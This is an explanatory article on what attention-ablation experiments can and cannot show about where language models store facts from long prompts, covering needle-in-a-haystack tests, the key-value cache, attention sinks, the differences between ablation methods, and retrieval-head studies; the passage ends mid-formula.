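# What attention ablation can and cannot show about where language models store information from long prompts

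## How does a language model retrieve a fact from a long prompt?

Attention ablation is a method for studying large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A researcher removes or alters part of a model's attention, the mechanism that carries information from one place in a text to another, and measures what the model can no longer do. Much of this work concerns long prompts. If someone pastes a hundred pages into a chatbot and asks about a single sentence on page 40, the model usually answers correctly. Researchers want to know which parts of the model found the sentence and where the sentence's content was in the meantime.

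Ablations provide fairly direct evidence of how a model finds a fact in a prompt, but less direct evidence of where it stores the fact. If retrieval fails when part of the model is removed, that part may have stored the fact, fetched it from elsewhere, or helped determine what to look for. Telling these possibilities apart requires knowing how a model processes a prompt step by step, and a single test sentence is enough to trace all the steps.

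### One sentence in a haystack

Researchers test whether a language model can retrieve a fact from a long prompt by placing a sentence that states it, called the needle, in a long irrelevant text, called the haystack. In *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval*, Michalak and Abreu (2025) used the needle "The best thing to do in San Francisco is eat a sandwich and sit ..." and built their haystacks from essays by the programmer and investor Paul Graham. Each prompt contains the haystack followed by the question "What is the best thing to do in San Francisco?". For models without chat training, the prompt ends with the cue "Here is the most relevant sentence in the context:". They used ten prompt lengths, up to 4,096 tokens (words or pieces of words), and ten needle depths, for a hundred prompts in all. Inspect Evals' *Needle in a Haystack (NIAH)*, part of a UK government evaluation suite,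 has the same design at a larger scale, by default with 15 lengths between 10,000 and 120,000 tokens and 15 needle positions.

The test works only if the model could not have answered without the prompt. In *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) chose needles unrelated to the surrounding text and inspected model outputs by hand to make sure that a right answer had to come from the prompt. The San Francisco sentence has since spread through public test code and may well be in the training data of recent models, so a right answer from those models is weaker evidence that they retrieved it from the prompt.

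Studies score the answers differently. Michalak and Abreu give one point for "eat a sandwich", one for "sunny day", half a point for "Dolores Park" and another half for "sit in Dolores Park". The exact needle scores five. One of their models, Jamba-Mini-1.6, kept adding a "to" that was missing from the needle, so they give that version four. They report the average as a percentage of five. An answer with every detail but without the sentence's opening words therefore scores 60%, and an average of 60% may mean that all the answers were like that, or that three in five were perfect and the rest scored zero. Inspect Evals has a second language model grade each answer from 1 to 10. *CItruS* (Bai, Zou and colleagues, 2024) uses ROUGE, a measure of word overlap. Passkey retrieval, a similar test, hides a number in repetitive filler and counts only an exact match.

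### From text to attention

The model first splits the prompt into tokens and gives each one a vector, a list of a few thousand numbers (4,096 in the open model Mistral 7B). This vector is the start of the residual stream at that position. The model then applies a stack of layers, 32 in Mistral 7B, each of which adds to the vector. In each layer, an attention step adds information from other positions, and then a small network called an MLP transforms the information at each position separately. In a standard transformer, the design behind most current language models, attention is the only operation that moves information between positions. *Thinking Outside the Box* (DeLise and Cromelin, 2026) bases its whole analysis on this fact, and most ablation studies also rely on it.

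Each attention layer contains many heads working in parallel, 32 per layer in Mistral 7B, so 1,024 altogether. From the residual stream at each position a head computes three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. Queries and keys serve to match positions with one another, and values are the content for copying. To produce its output at position p, the head takes the dot product of the query at p with the key of every position j up to and including p, divides by the square root of the vectors' length d, and turns the scores into weights with the softmax function:

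αₚⱼ = exp(qₚ·kⱼ / √d) / Σᵢ exp(qₚ·kᵢ / √d)

The weights are positive and sum to one. The head's output is the mixture of values that they define,

oₚ = Σⱼ αₚⱼ vⱼ

and the layer multiplies the outputs of all its heads by one more matrix and adds the result to the residual stream at p. Most current models also rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on the token's position, so that a match can depend on distance as well as content.

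The residual stream of the token "Dolores", in the middle of the haystack, begins with only the token's identity. After a few layers it can also contain some information from "San Francisco" and "sit in", which attention has brought over from earlier positions. It cannot contain anything about the question, because a token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, and the question comes later. The needle's keys and values are therefore the same whatever the question is.

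The model therefore has to do all the searching at later positions. At the final colon of the prompt, attention has gathered information from the question and the cue about what to retrieve. Some head there forms a query that matches keys inside the needle and copies the corresponding values into the colon's residual stream. The remaining layers turn that vector into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. "The" gets the highest probability, and the model appends it and repeats the procedure for the next token. Once the answer reaches "sit in", a head that does the copying should put most of its attention weight on "Dolores". Michalak and Abreu saw a similar pattern at the start of the answer, with a large attention peak on exactly the needle token due next. Wu and colleagues named heads that often behave this way "retrieval heads".

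### Reading the prompt and writing the answer

A model handles a prompt in two stages. In prefill, it processes all the prompt's tokens, in a single pass or a few large chunks, and stores every token's keys and values at every attention layer in the key-value cache. In decoding, it writes its answer one token at a time. At each step it computes vectors only for the newest token, reads the cache, and adds the new token's keys and values to it. Kannekanti, Chavan and Sandilya (2026), in *Shared KV Heads, Sliding Windows, and Vocabulary Size*, put the cache's size at 128 KiB per token for Mistral 7B, so the cache for a 4,096-token prompt takes up 512 MiB.

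Prefill covers the whole prompt, including the question and the final colon. The model computes the first token of the answer, "The", from the colon's last residual vector, so this token comes from prefill. Decoding in the strict sense begins when the model takes "The" as input and computes the second token. A test with a one-token answer can therefore finish without any decoding.

An ablation applied only during prefill covers both the haystack, which the model processes before it sees the question, and the question, when the model can already start searching. An ablation that begins when the model processes the first generated token does not affect the step that chose that token.

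### The cache and the residual stream

Any fact in the cached keys and values for one token at one layer is also in the residual stream entering that layer, because the model computes the keys and values from the residual stream by fixed operations: it rescales the vector, multiplies it by a matrix, and rotates the key. Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Residual Stream Is All You Need*, checked this on six models with between 135 million and 4 billion parameters. They captured the residual vectors entering each layer, recomputed the keys and values from them, and compared the results with the cached ones. In every layer with full attention, the difference was exactly zero. All six models also produced the same 30 tokens when the software reprocessed the whole text at each step instead of using the cache.

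The exception was Gemma 3 4B, where 29 of the 34 layers attend only to nearby tokens. In those layers, the recomputed values matched the cached ones, but the keys differed because the recomputation rotated each key by the token's position in the whole text, while the cached key used its position within the window. This difference in position numbering gives no reason to think that those keys hold extra content.

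Qasim and colleagues correctly conclude that the cache is redundant. They prove that it can be rebuilt from the residual vectors of all positions taken together. The proof does not show that the final position's vector is enough by itself, or identify which positions carry the fact about Dolores Park. The raw text of the prompt is also enough to rebuild the cache, so being able to rebuild it does not show where the model stores the fact.

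A token's keys and values at a given layer can leave out some of the information in its residual vector. In Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, the residual vector has 3,584 numbers, while one layer's keys and values for a token total only 1,024 (four sets of 128 for each), too few to carry everything in the vector. A probe, which is a small classifier trained on internal states, may therefore decode a fact from a token's residual stream that no later token can access through that layer's cache.

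### Windows, recurrent memory and sinks

Full attention takes a lot of computation on long texts, so some models restrict each token to a sliding window of the W most recent positions. A token outside the window can still have an influence through tokens in between. Suppose the needle lies 4,000 tokens before the end and the window is 2,048 wide. A token about halfway between can attend to the needle in one layer, and the final token can attend to that token in the next. *Mistral 7B* (2023) estimates that information can travel L × W tokens through L layers, or about 131,000 tokens for 32 layers and a window of 4,096. DeLise and Cromelin derive the exact limit as L(W − 1) for L attention layers, since a window of W positions spans W − 1 steps. RecurrentGemma-2B, one of Michalak and Abreu's models, has eight attention layers with windows of 2,048, which gives a limit of about 16,000 tokens,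 four times the length of their longest prompt.

Stacked layers of sliding-window attention could carry content further than one window, but a trained model does not necessarily send it that far. Kannekanti and colleagues hid a five-digit passkey in long prompts for the first version of Mistral 7B. The model found the passkey in all 72 trials where it was within 4,089 tokens of the end, and in none of the 62 where it was 4,098 or more tokens away. When they switched the window off and kept the same weights, the model found every passkey at those longer distances in prompts of 8,000 tokens, so the window had caused the failures. MIT HAN Lab's *Why Stacking Sliding Windows Can't See Very Far* offers a mathematical explanation. Information becomes more dilute with each hop between layers, so the practical reach stays at around one window however many layers there are.

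DeLise and Cromelin got a different result. They limited five models to a cache of the latest 512 tokens and asked for a one-token secret code whose own entries had just dropped out of the cache. Picking from four candidates, Meta's Muse Glimmer was right 100% of the time and an instruction-tuned Mistral 7B 97%, against 82% for Llama 3.1 8B and 47% and 32% for two small Qwen models; chance was 25%. Later tokens must have carried some information about the code. The results may disagree because a little information is enough to rank one candidate above three others, but probably not enough to reproduce a five-digit passkey. The studies also differ in window width and in the version of the model. Distance does not explain the disagreement, because the passkey failures start only a couple of tokens beyond the window.

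Hybrid models combine attention layers with recurrent layers, which give content another way to travel. Recurrent layers keep a running memory of fixed size and update it with every token. RecurrentGemma-2B has two recurrent layers before each attention layer and two more at the end. The running memory has no separate entry for "Dolores". *What Survives When Activation Steering Is Used as Memory* (2026) points out that the recurrent blocks of one Qwen model put every past token into a single state, so a researcher cannot cut the link to one token and leave the others alone. Recurrent layers can also be necessary for retrieval when attention does the copying. In *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026), retrieval in a hybrid Qwen model appears abruptly at one attention layer, yet removing an early recurrent block destroys it.

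Softmax weights must sum to one, so an attention head that finds no match still has to put its weight somewhere. In practice, much of it goes to the first few tokens of the text, regardless of their content. These tokens are called attention sinks, and *Sliding-window beats linear attention* (2026) describes them as repositories for unneeded attention. Performance collapses when a sliding window moves past them, and keeping just the first four tokens in view restores it. An ablation that happens to remove these tokens can therefore severely impair retrieval even though they contain nothing about San Francisco.

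### Where the fact could be

*Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2026) separates the tokens that state a fact, the other context tokens, and the position about to produce the answer. While the model writes, the fact could be stored in any of these places or in recurrent memory.

| Place | When the model fills it | How the answer can draw on it |
|---|---|---|
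| The needle's own cache entries | During prefill, before the question | Attention from the question's tokens or from the answer's |
| Cache entries of later tokens: filler, question, answer so far | During prefill; during decoding for the answer's tokens | Attention, even when the needle's own entries are out of reach |
| The recurrent state (hybrid models only) | At every token | Recurrent layers at each new position |
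| The residual stream at the final position | In the pass that produces the next token | Directly, since the next token depends on this vector alone |

In relay, a fact passes from its own tokens into the states of later tokens. Several places can then hold the fact at once, and the answer can draw on more than one. *What Survives When Activation Steering Is Used as Memory* reports a small test of this on Qwen2.5-1.5B, using seven facts such as "My dog's name is Pepper". Blocking the answer position's attention to the name removed 59% of the benefit of having the fact in the prompt, and only when the block covered the last five layers. The paper attributes the remaining benefit to relay.

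If the model answers correctly from the prompt, the information must eventually reach the final position, so finding it there shows almost nothing about where it was before.

### Three senses of "stored"

A claim that some state stores the fact can mean that the fact is present there, accessible there, or used from there. The fact is present if some procedure, such as a probe, can decode it from the state. It is accessible if the model could read it from the state with the computation it has left. It is used if the model does read it from the state on this prompt and the answer depends on that. A fact that is used must be accessible, and a fact that is accessible must be present, but a fact can be present without being accessible, or accessible without being used.

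Information from a prompt can remain in memory even when some layers cannot access it. Raschka notes in *sliding window attention* that a program can apply the window and still keep the full cache in memory. The windowed layers cannot attend to the entries older than the window, though those entries remain intact.

Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Positions Are Not Facts*, produced the same situation on purpose, and their experiment also shows why a claim has to specify which state it is about. They gave models a set of records followed by updates, let them process everything, and then hid the outdated records from attention while leaving the cached keys and values in place. Qwen3-4B still correctly answered 74% of questions about how things stood before the updates, compared with 88% when nothing was hidden. When they rebuilt the later tokens' entries with the old records hidden, accuracy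 dropped to 33%. So the model could not access the old records' own entries, although they were still in the cache, but it did use information from those records that later entries carried. This information was often a link between names more than a name, since the answer itself still appeared in the visible text in 520 of the 600 cases.

It is harder to show that a model can access a fact but does not use it. When an intact model failed the needle test and made something up, Wu and colleagues found that its retrieval heads attended mostly to the first token, the attention sink, although nothing stopped them from attending to the needle. The fact may still have been inaccessible if the model could not match it to the question. Because the needle's cache entries do not depend on the question, one can test this by keeping the cached haystack unchanged, rewording the question, and seeing whether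 the model then answers correctly.

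## What does an attention ablation change?

Researchers often write that they "masked" or "knocked out" an attention head. These terms can refer to at least six operations, which act at different points in the attention calculation and produce different outputs. A hypothetical head with only three tokens in its context is enough to show how they differ.

Suppose that at the final position of the prompt this head gives a weight of 0.6 to the needle, 0.3 to an attention sink and 0.1 to another token. Suppose also that the values are single numbers instead of vectors, with 10 for the needle, 0 for the sink and 2 for the other token. The head's normal output is 0.6 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.1 × 2 = 6.2. In the table, R is the set of positions the researcher wants to cut off (here only the needle), and r is the total weight on them (here 0.6).

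| Operation | The head's new output | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| None | Σⱼ αⱼvⱼ | 6.2 |
| Blocking attention to R | Σ αⱼvⱼ / (1 − r), summing over j outside R | 0.5 |
| Zeroing the weights on R | Σ αⱼvⱼ, summing over j outside R | 0.2 |
| Zeroing the values in R | The same sum | 0.2 |
| Forcing uniform attention | (1/n) Σⱼ vⱼ, for n visible tokens | 4.0 |
| Zeroing the head's output | 0 | 0 |
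| Replacing the output with its mean | The average output over a set of reference prompts | Depends on the prompts |
| Replacing cache entries with another prompt's | Σⱼ α̃ⱼṽⱼ, using the new keys and values | Depends on the other prompt |

The researcher also has to choose which heads, layers and query positions to intervene on, and whether to do so during prefill, decoding or both. If a report omits any of these choices, readers cannot tell exactly which experiment the researcher ran.

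### Blocking attention or zeroing its weights

To block attention to the positions in R, a researcher sets their scores to minus infinity before the softmax. Their exponentials become zero, so the softmax divides the others by a smaller sum. *WISH* (Wahba, Iyengar and colleagues, 2026), a study of models that describe images, shows that every remaining weight grows by the same factor, 1/(1 − r), so the weights still sum to one. In the example, the sink's weight goes from 0.3 to 0.75 and the other token's from 0.1 to 0.25, and the output is 0.25 × 2 = 0.5.

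Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, used this operation, which they called "attention knockout". They studied facts that models know from training, such as that Apple owns Beats Music. In the 48-layer version of GPT-2, they stopped the last position from attending to the subject's tokens in every head of nine neighbouring layers at a time. If they had blocked only one layer, the model could have fetched the same information in the next. Blocking the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. They wrote that their method tests "where critical information propagates rather than where it is located".

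In zeroing, a researcher sets the chosen attention weights to zero after the softmax, as He et al. do in their work on copying. The other weights keep their values, so in the example they sum to only 0.4 and the output is 0.2.

The blocked output is always the zeroed output divided by 1 − r, which makes it 2.5 times as large here. If the head had 99% of its weight on the needle, it would be 100 times as large. Zeroing would then remove nearly all of the head's output, while blocking would amplify whatever the head had picked up from the remaining 1% to the strength of a normal output. So the two methods differ most for heads that attend almost entirely to the needle, which retrieval studies usually target.

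Blocking also compares the needle with whatever takes its place. Wahba and colleagues derive an approximation for how much a block lowers the score of the answer:

drop ≈ Σ αⱼ(Gⱼ − Ḡ) / (1 − r), summing over j in R

Here Gⱼ is how fast the answer's score rises with the weight on token j, and Ḡ is the attention-weighted average of these rates over all tokens. In the three-token example, if the score is the head's output, Gⱼ is token j's value and the formula is exact. It gives 0.6 × (10 − 6.2) / 0.4 = 5.7, which matches the drop from 6.2 to 0.5. If the other two tokens also had the value 10, the drop would be zero. Blocking a head's attention to the needle can therefore leave its output almost unchanged, even if the head had been reading the needle, because its attention moves to tokens that carry the same content.

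*Cultural Binding Heads in Language Models* (2026) includes a useful control for experiments of this kind. The paper blocks attention between an item and the cultural identity it belongs to, and also blocks attention between the item and an unrelated identity. In a needle test, the equivalent control would be to block a stretch of the haystack that is as long as the needle and receives a similar amount of attention.

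Zeroing the needle's value gives 0.2, the same as zeroing its weight, but it usually affects more of the computation. A weight applies to only one head and one attending position, while a cached value is available to every later position and, in many models, is shared by several heads. Zeroing the needle's key as well would not block attention to the needle. A zero key gives a score of 0, and the exponential of 0 is 1, so the needle still receives some attention.

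### Removing or replacing the head's output

Zeroing a head's output removes everything the head contributes at a position, including what it got from tokens other than the needle. This is easy to get wrong, because a researcher has to zero the head's share before the layer multiplies all its heads' outputs by the matrix that mixes them. After that step, the same slice of numbers contains contributions from every head.

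Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found the mistake in existing code and measured its effects on GPT-2 small, which has 144 heads. The task was to continue a repeated sequence of four words, a very short form of copying from the prompt. Across heads, the ablation effects from the faulty and correct versions had a correlation of 0.057, and the two lists of the five most important heads did not overlap. On DistilGPT2, the correlation was 0.001.

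A researcher can replace an attention head's output with its mean over a set of reference prompts instead of with zero. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) describes a head's output as its mean plus a deviation that depends on the input. Zero ablation removes both, whereas mean ablation removes only the deviation. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) presents this as an advantage, because a researcher can remove what varies between prompts and keep generic processing such as grammar.

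Mean ablation can be misleading in needle tests. Michalak and Abreu's hundred prompts all contain the San Francisco sentence, so a retrieval head's mean output over such a set, taken at the same point in the answer, would contain the needle's content. In the three-token example, every prompt would give an output near 6.2, and so would the mean. The prompts used to compute the mean need to contain different needles or no needle.

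Two more methods replace the head's output with its output on one other prompt. Resample ablation chooses that prompt at random. Counterfactual ablation uses the original prompt with only the relevant detail changed, for example the same haystack with a different needle.

An ablation can also change only the head's attention weights and leave the values alone. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) does this in two ways. One gives equal weight to every visible token, and the other replaces the head's attention pattern with its average over the dataset. In the example, uniform attention gives 4.0, which is closer to the normal output than any other ablation with a definite result in the table, but only because the needle is one of three tokens. In a prompt of 4,096 tokens, a needle of about 20 tokens would receive half a percent of the attention.

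### Damage that has nothing to do with the fact

All these operations replace what they remove with something, even if only a zero. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) distinguishes two ways this can hurt a model's performance. In "deletion", the model loses information it needs. In "spoofing", the replacement misleads the later layers. It may resemble the output for some other input, or conflict with the rest of the model's state in a way that never occurred in training.

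They separated deletion from spoofing by searching for the constant output that did the least harm. A constant contains no information about the input, so it deletes as much as a zero does, and any extra harm from the zero must be spoofing. They tested this on GPT-2 small with sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", where the model should continue with "John". For each attention head and MLP block, they measured how far the predictions moved from those of the intact model. For the median component, the best constant caused 11.1% of the change that zeroing caused, 17.7% of the change from resampling and 33.0% of the change from the mean. So roughly nine tenths of a typical component's apparent importance under zero ablation came from spoofing. Counterfactual ablation came much closer to the best constant, which caused 88.9% as much change.

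These figures come from one small model and one task, and the best constant may include a fixed contribution that the model needs from the head. Someone who wants to know whether a model can run without a head at all may therefore prefer zeroing. *Thinking Sparks!* takes this position and treats a large effect from zeroing only as evidence of "necessity under complete removal". But spoofing is a serious problem for the narrower question of whether a head supplied a particular fact.

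An intervention can put a model in a state it does not normally reach, even if every part of that state is natural. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a simple proof in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose that a model's natural states fill a disc of radius 1. Combining the horizontal coordinate of the rightmost point with the vertical coordinate of the top point gives a state √2 from the centre, outside the disc. They also found that three common intervention methods pushed real models' states away from their natural range. Such a shift is harmless if it does not affect later layers, but "pernicious" if it activates pathways that the model does not normally use, which can even produce the behaviour the researcher expected. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) points out that this is hard to detect because, in a real network, nobody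 knows beforehand which interventions succeed for the right reason.

Blocking attention to a sink can make a head's output much larger. A sink's value is usually close to zero, so its weight mainly determines the size of the head's output. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (Fu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) writes the output as (1 − sink weight) multiplied by a weighted average of the other values. In the three-token example, zeroing the sink's weight changes nothing, because its value is 0. Blocking the sink rescales the other weights from a total of 0.7 to 1, which raises the output from 6.2 to 6.2 / 0.7, or about 8.9. If a head put 95% of its weight on the sink because no other token was relevant, blocking the sink would make the output twenty times as large.

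If many heads do this at once, the model breaks. In *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Language Models*, Rulli, Petruzzi and colleagues (2025) blocked attention to a single sink token in Llama 3.1 8B. Its score on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, fell from 85% to 2%, and its score on the programming test HumanEval from 66% to zero. Fu and colleagues instead set the first token's cached values to zero in Qwen3-8B and left the attention weights unchanged. The GSM8K score barely changed, from 87.64% to 87.57%. The score on the knowledge test MMLU fell from 75.42% to 50.27%, but not when they restricted the change to heads that gave the first token more than three quarters of their attention on average. The comparison is rough because the models differ, but the results fit the formula's prediction that the first token's content hardly matters in heads that use it as a sink, while the attention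 weight it receives does.

*Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) describes a disagreement about whether a sink is a null position or a staging area where the model stores information for later. Under either view, a sink at the first token cannot hold information about the needle, because it comes before the needle. *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026) reports that switching off a few dimensions of the internal state at just one sink token reduced all four reported test scores to 0.00, while doing the same at a randomly chosen token from another set of candidate sinks left the scores near normal.

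Ablating attention can cause errors in later layers. Each layer rescales the residual stream before using it, so removing one large contribution changes the relative size of all the others. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) describes how zeroing a component that is irrelevant to a task can disturb later components that are relevant to it. In those experiments, a reduced model had to keep more of its components to perform well when the removed ones were set to zero than when they were set to their means. Errors can also build up during decoding, because each wrong token joins the cache and affects the next.

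One way to check for such general damage is to test the model on a second task that should not depend on the ablated heads. Huang zeroed heads with the corrected code and selected the five with the largest effects on half of the copying examples. On the other half, zeroing one of these heads lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.412 on average, compared with 0.029 for random heads. But zeroing them also hurt simple arithmetic. It hurt copying more, but the gap between the two tasks was not clearly larger than the gap for random heads (p = 0.078), and the evidence for a difference was weaker still in a larger run (p = 0.274). Huang could see the harm to arithmetic only in the probabilities, because GPT-2 small got every arithmetic problem wrong even before any heads were zeroed.

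### Swapping in another prompt's cache

The last operation in the table replaces cached entries. If the new entry for the needle matches the query as well as the old one did but has the value 4, the three-token head outputs 0.6 × 4 + 0.2 = 2.6. In *Probing the Prompt KV Cache*, Bannihatti Kumar, Arivazhagan and colleagues (2026) replaced entries on a large scale and showed how much the choice of replacement matters.

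Their procedure has three settings: a layer cutoff L, an onset W and a donor cache. The model processes the prompt normally and writes W tokens of its answer. Then, in every layer from L upward, the program replaces the keys and values at all prompt positions with the donor's. The entries for the answer's tokens stay unchanged, and the model finishes its answer from the altered cache. They tried every third layer as the cutoff and every fifth step up to 200 as the onset.

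The simplest donor cache is all zeros. A second, called "blank", comes from running the model on a prompt of the same length as the real one. This prompt keeps the usual chat template, with its markers for the user's and the assistant's turns, but has only the letter "a" repeated in place of the user's text. The other three donors come from prompts about different programming problems.

Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B, Gemma-3-4B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct were tested on 100 problems each from GSM8K and two sets of programming problems, HumanEval and MBPP. Without any intervention, the four models solved between 81% and 95% of the GSM8K problems.

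Qwen3-4B has 36 layers, numbered from 0, and scores 90% on GSM8K without any replacement. Replacing the cache in layers 30 to 35 at the start of decoding lowered the score to 88% with the blank cache and to 48% with zeros. Neither donor contains anything about the problem, so if the model had failed under zeros because it could no longer read the problem in those layers, it should have failed under the blank cache too. The missing content therefore explains at most about two of the 42 points lost with zeros, and with 100 problems a two-point difference could easily be chance. Testing only zeros would have suggested that the model depends heavily on information about the problem in the top layers' cache.

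Bannihatti Kumar and colleagues conclude that the upper layers need the prompt's form, meaning the chat template and the positional structure, but can do without its content. The claim about content is well supported for these layers and tasks. The claim about form is less certain, because zeros differ from the blank cache in other ways. Zeros remove the attention sink, and the empty entries still take a share of the attention. Suppose that the prompt has 100 positions and the newest token's score for itself is 3. The exponential of that score is about 20, against 1 for each empty entry, so the token keeps about 20/120 of the attention, or 17%. The rest goes to empty entries that add nothing to the head's output, which is then much weaker than usual. Bannihatti Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that the blank cache does not reveal which structural elements matter. A donor that kept the real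 entries for the first few tokens and put zeros everywhere else would help to find out.

The score depends heavily on the cutoff. With zeros from layer 27 upward it was 1%, while from layer 33 both donors matched the clean score. At low cutoffs, both failed when the replacement came at the start of decoding. Replacing the cache later helped, presumably because the answer had by then restated much of the problem. With a cutoff of 27, the blank cache gave 87% after 25 steps, while zeros needed about 170. That second figure probably makes zeros look more effective than they are. The paper gives a median length of 147 for GSM8K, and if this refers to the answers, as the range of onsets suggests, more than half of them were already complete by step 170. The blank cache recovered sooner than zeros in all four models, though the gap was smaller in Qwen3-8B.

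In the sample answers at cutoff 27 and onset 0, Qwen3-4B lost a number and two names with the blank cache, but its arithmetic stayed coherent. One problem asked for the price of a $100 dog grooming after a 30% discount, and the model calculated a 10% discount and answered $90. In another, Lily and Amy became Lia and Ava. Needle tests measure recall of this kind of detail. With zeros instead of the blank cache, the model got as far as the cost of the dog and then repeated "dog" indefinitely.

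Donors with content of their own show spoofing particularly clearly. For these, the researchers built 180 programming prompts from 90 problems in nine families, posing each problem once for each of two algorithms. In one example, with a cutoff of 12 and an onset of 15, Qwen3-4B had to sort points by their distance from the origin, using merge sort. When the donor prompt asked for a merge sort of colours by brightness, the model wrote a function with the right name that calculated the brightness of colours. With a donor about prime numbers, it wrote a test for primes under the same name. The donor's content in these answers is also positive evidence that the model read those entries. In Qwen3-8B and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, where the paper plots recovery for all of these donors, recovery required the most decoding before the replacement when the donor was an unrelated problem and the least when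 it was the blank cache, so wrong information did more harm than none in this setting.

These results do not carry over directly to needle tests. The prompts were short, and GSM8K solutions usually restate the problem, whereas a model looking for a needle has to find one sentence among thousands of tokens. With a cutoff of 30, the lower 30 layers also kept their cache, so the model could still read the whole problem there. If the heads that copy a needle are above the cutoff, a blank cache could make retrieval fail completely even though it lowers the GSM8K score by only two points.

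The replacement also comes too late to affect the first token of the answer, because the published pseudocode computes that token before the loop that makes the replacement. Even an onset of 0 leaves it unchanged. (As printed, the loop counts from step 1, so an onset of 0 would never trigger the replacement. The scores show that the replacement did happen, presumably at the first step of the loop.) One of the programming answers with zeros from layer 27 is consistent with this. It began with the correct keyword, "def", and then broke down into repetitions of "arm". The same intervention would have no effect on a needle test with a one-token answer.

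## What has removing retrieval heads shown?

Research on retrieval heads began when Wu and colleagues looked for attention heads that copy from the needle, then switched those heads off and tested whether the model could still retrieve it.

To find the heads, they scored every head in a model during decoding. Whenever the model generated a token of the needle, they checked whether the head's largest attention weight fell on that same token inside the needle. If it did, they counted this as a copy. With k for the set of tokens in the needle and g for the set of tokens the head copied,

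retrieval score = |g ∩ k| / |k|

so a head that copies nine tokens of a ten-token needle scores 0.9. Each model went through about 600 tests: three needles, each with its own question and haystack, at 20 prompt lengths from 1,000 to 50,000 tokens and at ten depths. A head with an average score above 0.1 counts as a retrieval head.

Between 3% and 6% of a model's heads passed this threshold, and 45% to 73% never copied anything. Scores varied widely among the heads that passed. One of the models was Llama 2 7B 80K, a version of Meta's Llama 2 with extra training on long texts. In the notes to the published code, nightdessert's *Retrieval Head* (2024), its top two heads have average scores of 0.94 and 0.92, while the tenth has only 0.40. Twelve of its 1,024 heads copied at least one token in every context the researchers tried, while weaker heads were active only for certain phrases, such as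 "eating a sandwich".

In the second step, Wu and colleagues tested the models with needles they had not used for scoring. Masking the top 20 heads of Llama 2 7B 80K cut its needle accuracy to 63.6%, compared with 94.7% when they masked 20 random heads. All three models in this test scored below 50% when they masked 50 retrieval heads, about 5% of the total.

The wrong answers changed as more heads were masked. Once the heads with scores above 0.4 were masked, the models began to leave out details, answering "Go to Dolores park on a sunny day" without mentioning the sandwich. With more heads masked, they increasingly made up answers, such as going to the beach or visiting the Golden Gate Bridge. They also sometimes extracted an irrelevant passage from the haystack, but they did that without masking too.

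Masking 100 retrieval heads probably damages more than retrieval. Wu and colleagues conclude that masking these heads affects facts and leaves fluency intact, but their own examples with 100 heads masked fit this less well. In one, the prompt described the glowing sands of an invented place, the Duskveil Desert. When asked about the desert, the model wrote about gnomes and "the Derva cavern region" in a sentence that hardly makes sense. With 100 random heads masked instead, it correctly mentioned glowing sands, heat and rare minerals.

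### What "masking" meant

Wu and colleagues do not define masking in their paper. According to nightdessert's notes, the code masks the head in the attention matrix, or masks the query when it uses FlashAttention, a faster attention routine.

If masking the query means setting it to zero, its dot product with every key is also zero, so the head stays active but attends uniformly to all visible tokens. Masking in the attention matrix could mean setting the weights to zero, which removes the head's output, or setting all the scores to the same very low number, which also produces uniform attention.

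The paper and the notes also leave open whether the researchers masked the heads during prefill, decoding or both. The scoring covered only decoding, because the code processes the prompt with FlashAttention, which does not return attention weights, and switches to ordinary attention for the answer. Because the masking stage is unknown, the drop to 63.6% has two possible explanations. If the researchers masked the heads throughout, they also changed the residual stream at every haystack token, and with it the cache entries in later layers, including the needle's, so the model may have failed because those entries were damaged. If they masked the heads only during decoding, the needle's entries were unchanged, and the failure must have come from how the model used them.

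Later studies used other operations under the same name. Ma and Okazaki (2026), in *From Interpretability to Performance*, set the head's columns in the layer's output matrix to zero, which removes its output at every position and in both stages. Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026), in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, replaced each head's query with its average over 50 prompts. They did this at every decoding step according to their main text, but at every token position according to an appendix, and their description of the software says it sets queries to zero. They describe the resulting attention as roughly uniform. A zero query makes it exactly uniform, but an average query can still favour some keys, including the attention sink's. With either query, the head can no longer select tokens based on the question.

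### Different detectors choose different heads

Which heads count as retrieval heads depends on the measure used. Wu and colleagues scored heads only on word-for-word copying while the model writes its answer. In *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) instead measured attention from the question to the relevant document. For each question token, they summed the head's attention weights on that document, then averaged the sums across the question's tokens. This attention occurs during prefill and requires no copying.

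They chose heads using 70 questions from LongMemEval, a test of how well chat assistants remember past conversations. In Llama 3.1 8B, only eight of their top 32 heads were also in the top 32 by the copying score. Masking their 32 heads made needle retrieval fail almost completely. Masking the 32 copying heads did much less damage, even though those heads had been chosen on needle tests and theirs had not.

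The choice of examples mattered less than the choice of measure. When Zhang and colleagues applied their score to three separate sets of 128 questions, any two of the resulting lists of 64 heads shared at least 50. They also used the attention of 16 selected heads to pick out relevant passages in LongMemEval. Heads chosen by applying this score to LongMemEval's own examples found 85.6% of the passages, and heads chosen by applying it to needle tests found 83.4%. The copying heads found 81.5%, and random heads found 59.8%.

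Gema and colleagues scored heads by what they add to the answer. Their method, LOCOS, starts from the answer token's logit, the raw score that the softmax turns into a probability. The contribution of position j through one head is

φⱼ = u · (αⱼ W vⱼ)

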